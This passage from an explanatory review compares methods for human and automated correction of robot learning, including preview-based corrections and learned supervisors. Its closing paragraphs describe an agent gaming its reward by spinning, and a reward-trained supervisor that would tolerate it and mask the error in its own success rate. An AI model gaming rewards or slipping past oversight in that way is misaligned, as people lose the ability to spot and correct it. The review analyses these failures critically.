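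The program then reuses the correction by assuming that the person would also prefer their action to the agent's in the next four predicted states, so each step of steering produces five comparisons instead of one. The agent is trained to make the person's action more likely than its own in all five states, and also to imitate the person directly. In a test with a simulated expert, the full method succeeded in 81% of drives, compared with 42% for imitation alone.

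This assumption fails if the program applies it too far ahead. A driver who steers left around a parked van probably still wants to go left a moment later, but the same action ten steps later could take the car off the road. In Cai and colleagues' tests, success was highest with four predicted states and declined with longer forecasts, as the program learned from more preferences that nobody had expressed.

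The savings also depended heavily on the task. With simulated experts, PPL learned to wipe a table from 200 steps of expert control, compared with 2,300 for PVP. For fitting a ring over a peg, PPL needed 48,000 steps and PVP 49,000, though PPL succeeded more often. Most forecasts came from running the simulator, which isn't possible with a real car. In MetaDrive, forecasts from a simple vehicle model that treats all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well, with 78% success.

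A session with a person took only 12 minutes, but the person had to watch all of it. Cai and colleagues say the forecasts make supervision less mentally demanding, but they measured only steering.

### Correcting an error before it happens

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tried previews on a real robot arm. In their method, PHIL, the operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's next one and a half seconds of motion in the space around the robot. If the motion looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot makes it. The policy keeps predicting every half second during the takeover, and the program pairs each rejected prediction with the motion the robot made instead. PHIL's comparisons therefore start from states the robot reached rather than predicted ones.

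With five correction episodes per condition, PHIL raised the average success rate of one type of policy to 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger used corrections made without the preview, and it imitated them instead of learning from comparisons. Further tests separated the effects of these two differences. The table gives averages over four tasks, using the fewest initial demonstrations.

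| Correction episodes | Imitation | Learning from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Five without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| Two with it and three without | 52% | 12% |
| Five with the preview | 40% | 54% |

The preview did little for imitation, and the comparisons helped only when every correction came from a session with the preview. Mixing sessions with and without the preview ruined PHIL's performance but gave imitation its best result, which was almost as good as PHIL's best. An operator whose corrections are sometimes late could produce a similar mixture, so imitation may be the safer choice outside the laboratory.

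Corrections made with the preview led to smoother behaviour. Over 120 successful episodes, policies that imitated corrections made without it performed 214 recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, compared with 21 for policies that imitated corrections made with it. The study doesn't show that PHIL shortens supervision, because every condition had the same number of correction episodes. The preview also covers only one and a half seconds of motion, so it can't reveal a fault that only becomes clear over a whole episode.

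### Programs that take over instead of people

Liu and colleagues went further and replaced the operator with fixed rules. They found that people had to step in during HIL-SERL training when the arm hovered around one spot, when bad value estimates drove it away from its target, or when an obstacle got in its way. Their system, AutoSERL, handles these cases with a single recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the recorded path, AutoSERL usually guides it back. If the arm gets stuck near the object, AutoSERL replays part of the recording. It stops intervening once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten such interventions.

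AutoSERL reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL in five of six tasks, though people still labelled successes by hand. Its rules depend on the arm's position and can miss what the gripper is doing. In Lin and colleagues' ring-moving task, the gripper closed without grasping the ring. AutoSERL brought the arm back to the path, and the robot completed the motion without the ring.

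UniIntervene learns when to take over. It estimates the value V of the robot's situation and calculates a risk from the last few changes in that value:

risk = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ (expected progress − actual progress i steps ago).

Suppose V is 0.4, the expected progress is 0.02 per step and the robot has made no progress for five steps. Without discounting, the risk is (1 − 0.4) × 5 × 0.02 = 0.06, whereas a robot progressing at the expected rate has a risk of zero. When the risk is high enough, the program looks up a similar past failure and steers the robot towards a better state that it reached afterwards. On average across five tasks, people controlled 14.6% of the steps, down from 34.3% with HIL-SERL, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

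Deng and colleagues warn that the learned supervisor may step in too early or too late if its value estimate is poor. A wrong objective is a more serious problem. The estimate comes from recordings whose step labels rise steadily from 0 to 1 in a successful episode and stay at 0 in a failed one. A robot that succeeds by dragging its arm through somebody's papers gets the same labels as a careful one. If a careful robot slows down to go around a glass, its lack of progress could trigger a takeover that pushes it back towards the direct route, even though the person wanted it to go around.

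UniIntervene++ adjusts its supervision as the robot learns. A scheduler chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that follows a demonstration, and a program of task-specific movements. It periodically withdraws assistance to test how much the robot can do alone. People controlled only 0.77% of the steps, and the robots succeeded in 89.7% of test trials. The improvement over UniIntervene is hard to judge because UniIntervene's human-control rates for two tasks are identical in both papers and may not come from new runs.

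The 0.77% figure also understates the total human effort. In the ring task, people steered for about 24 seconds of a 131-minute run, but the system still relied on a person to step in if the robot became unsafe. Automatic helpers or people controlled 56% of all steps across the five tasks. Some of the work also moved from steering to programming, because somebody had to supply the task-specific movements. The success rate was zero in both tasks that the researchers tested without them.

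The scheduler learns from the task reward minus a penalty for using the helpers. It would therefore learn to leave the spinning agent alone, because crossing the grid earns less task reward than spinning, even without the penalty. A person who took over would at least see that spinning is wrong.

Saunders and colleagues' Blocker avoids this error because it learns from a person's decisions instead of the game's score. It can still miss behaviour the person never saw, so Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for more sessions as the agent changes. A supervisor that learns from the reward needs these checks even more, because a success rate calculated from the same reward would not reveal the error.
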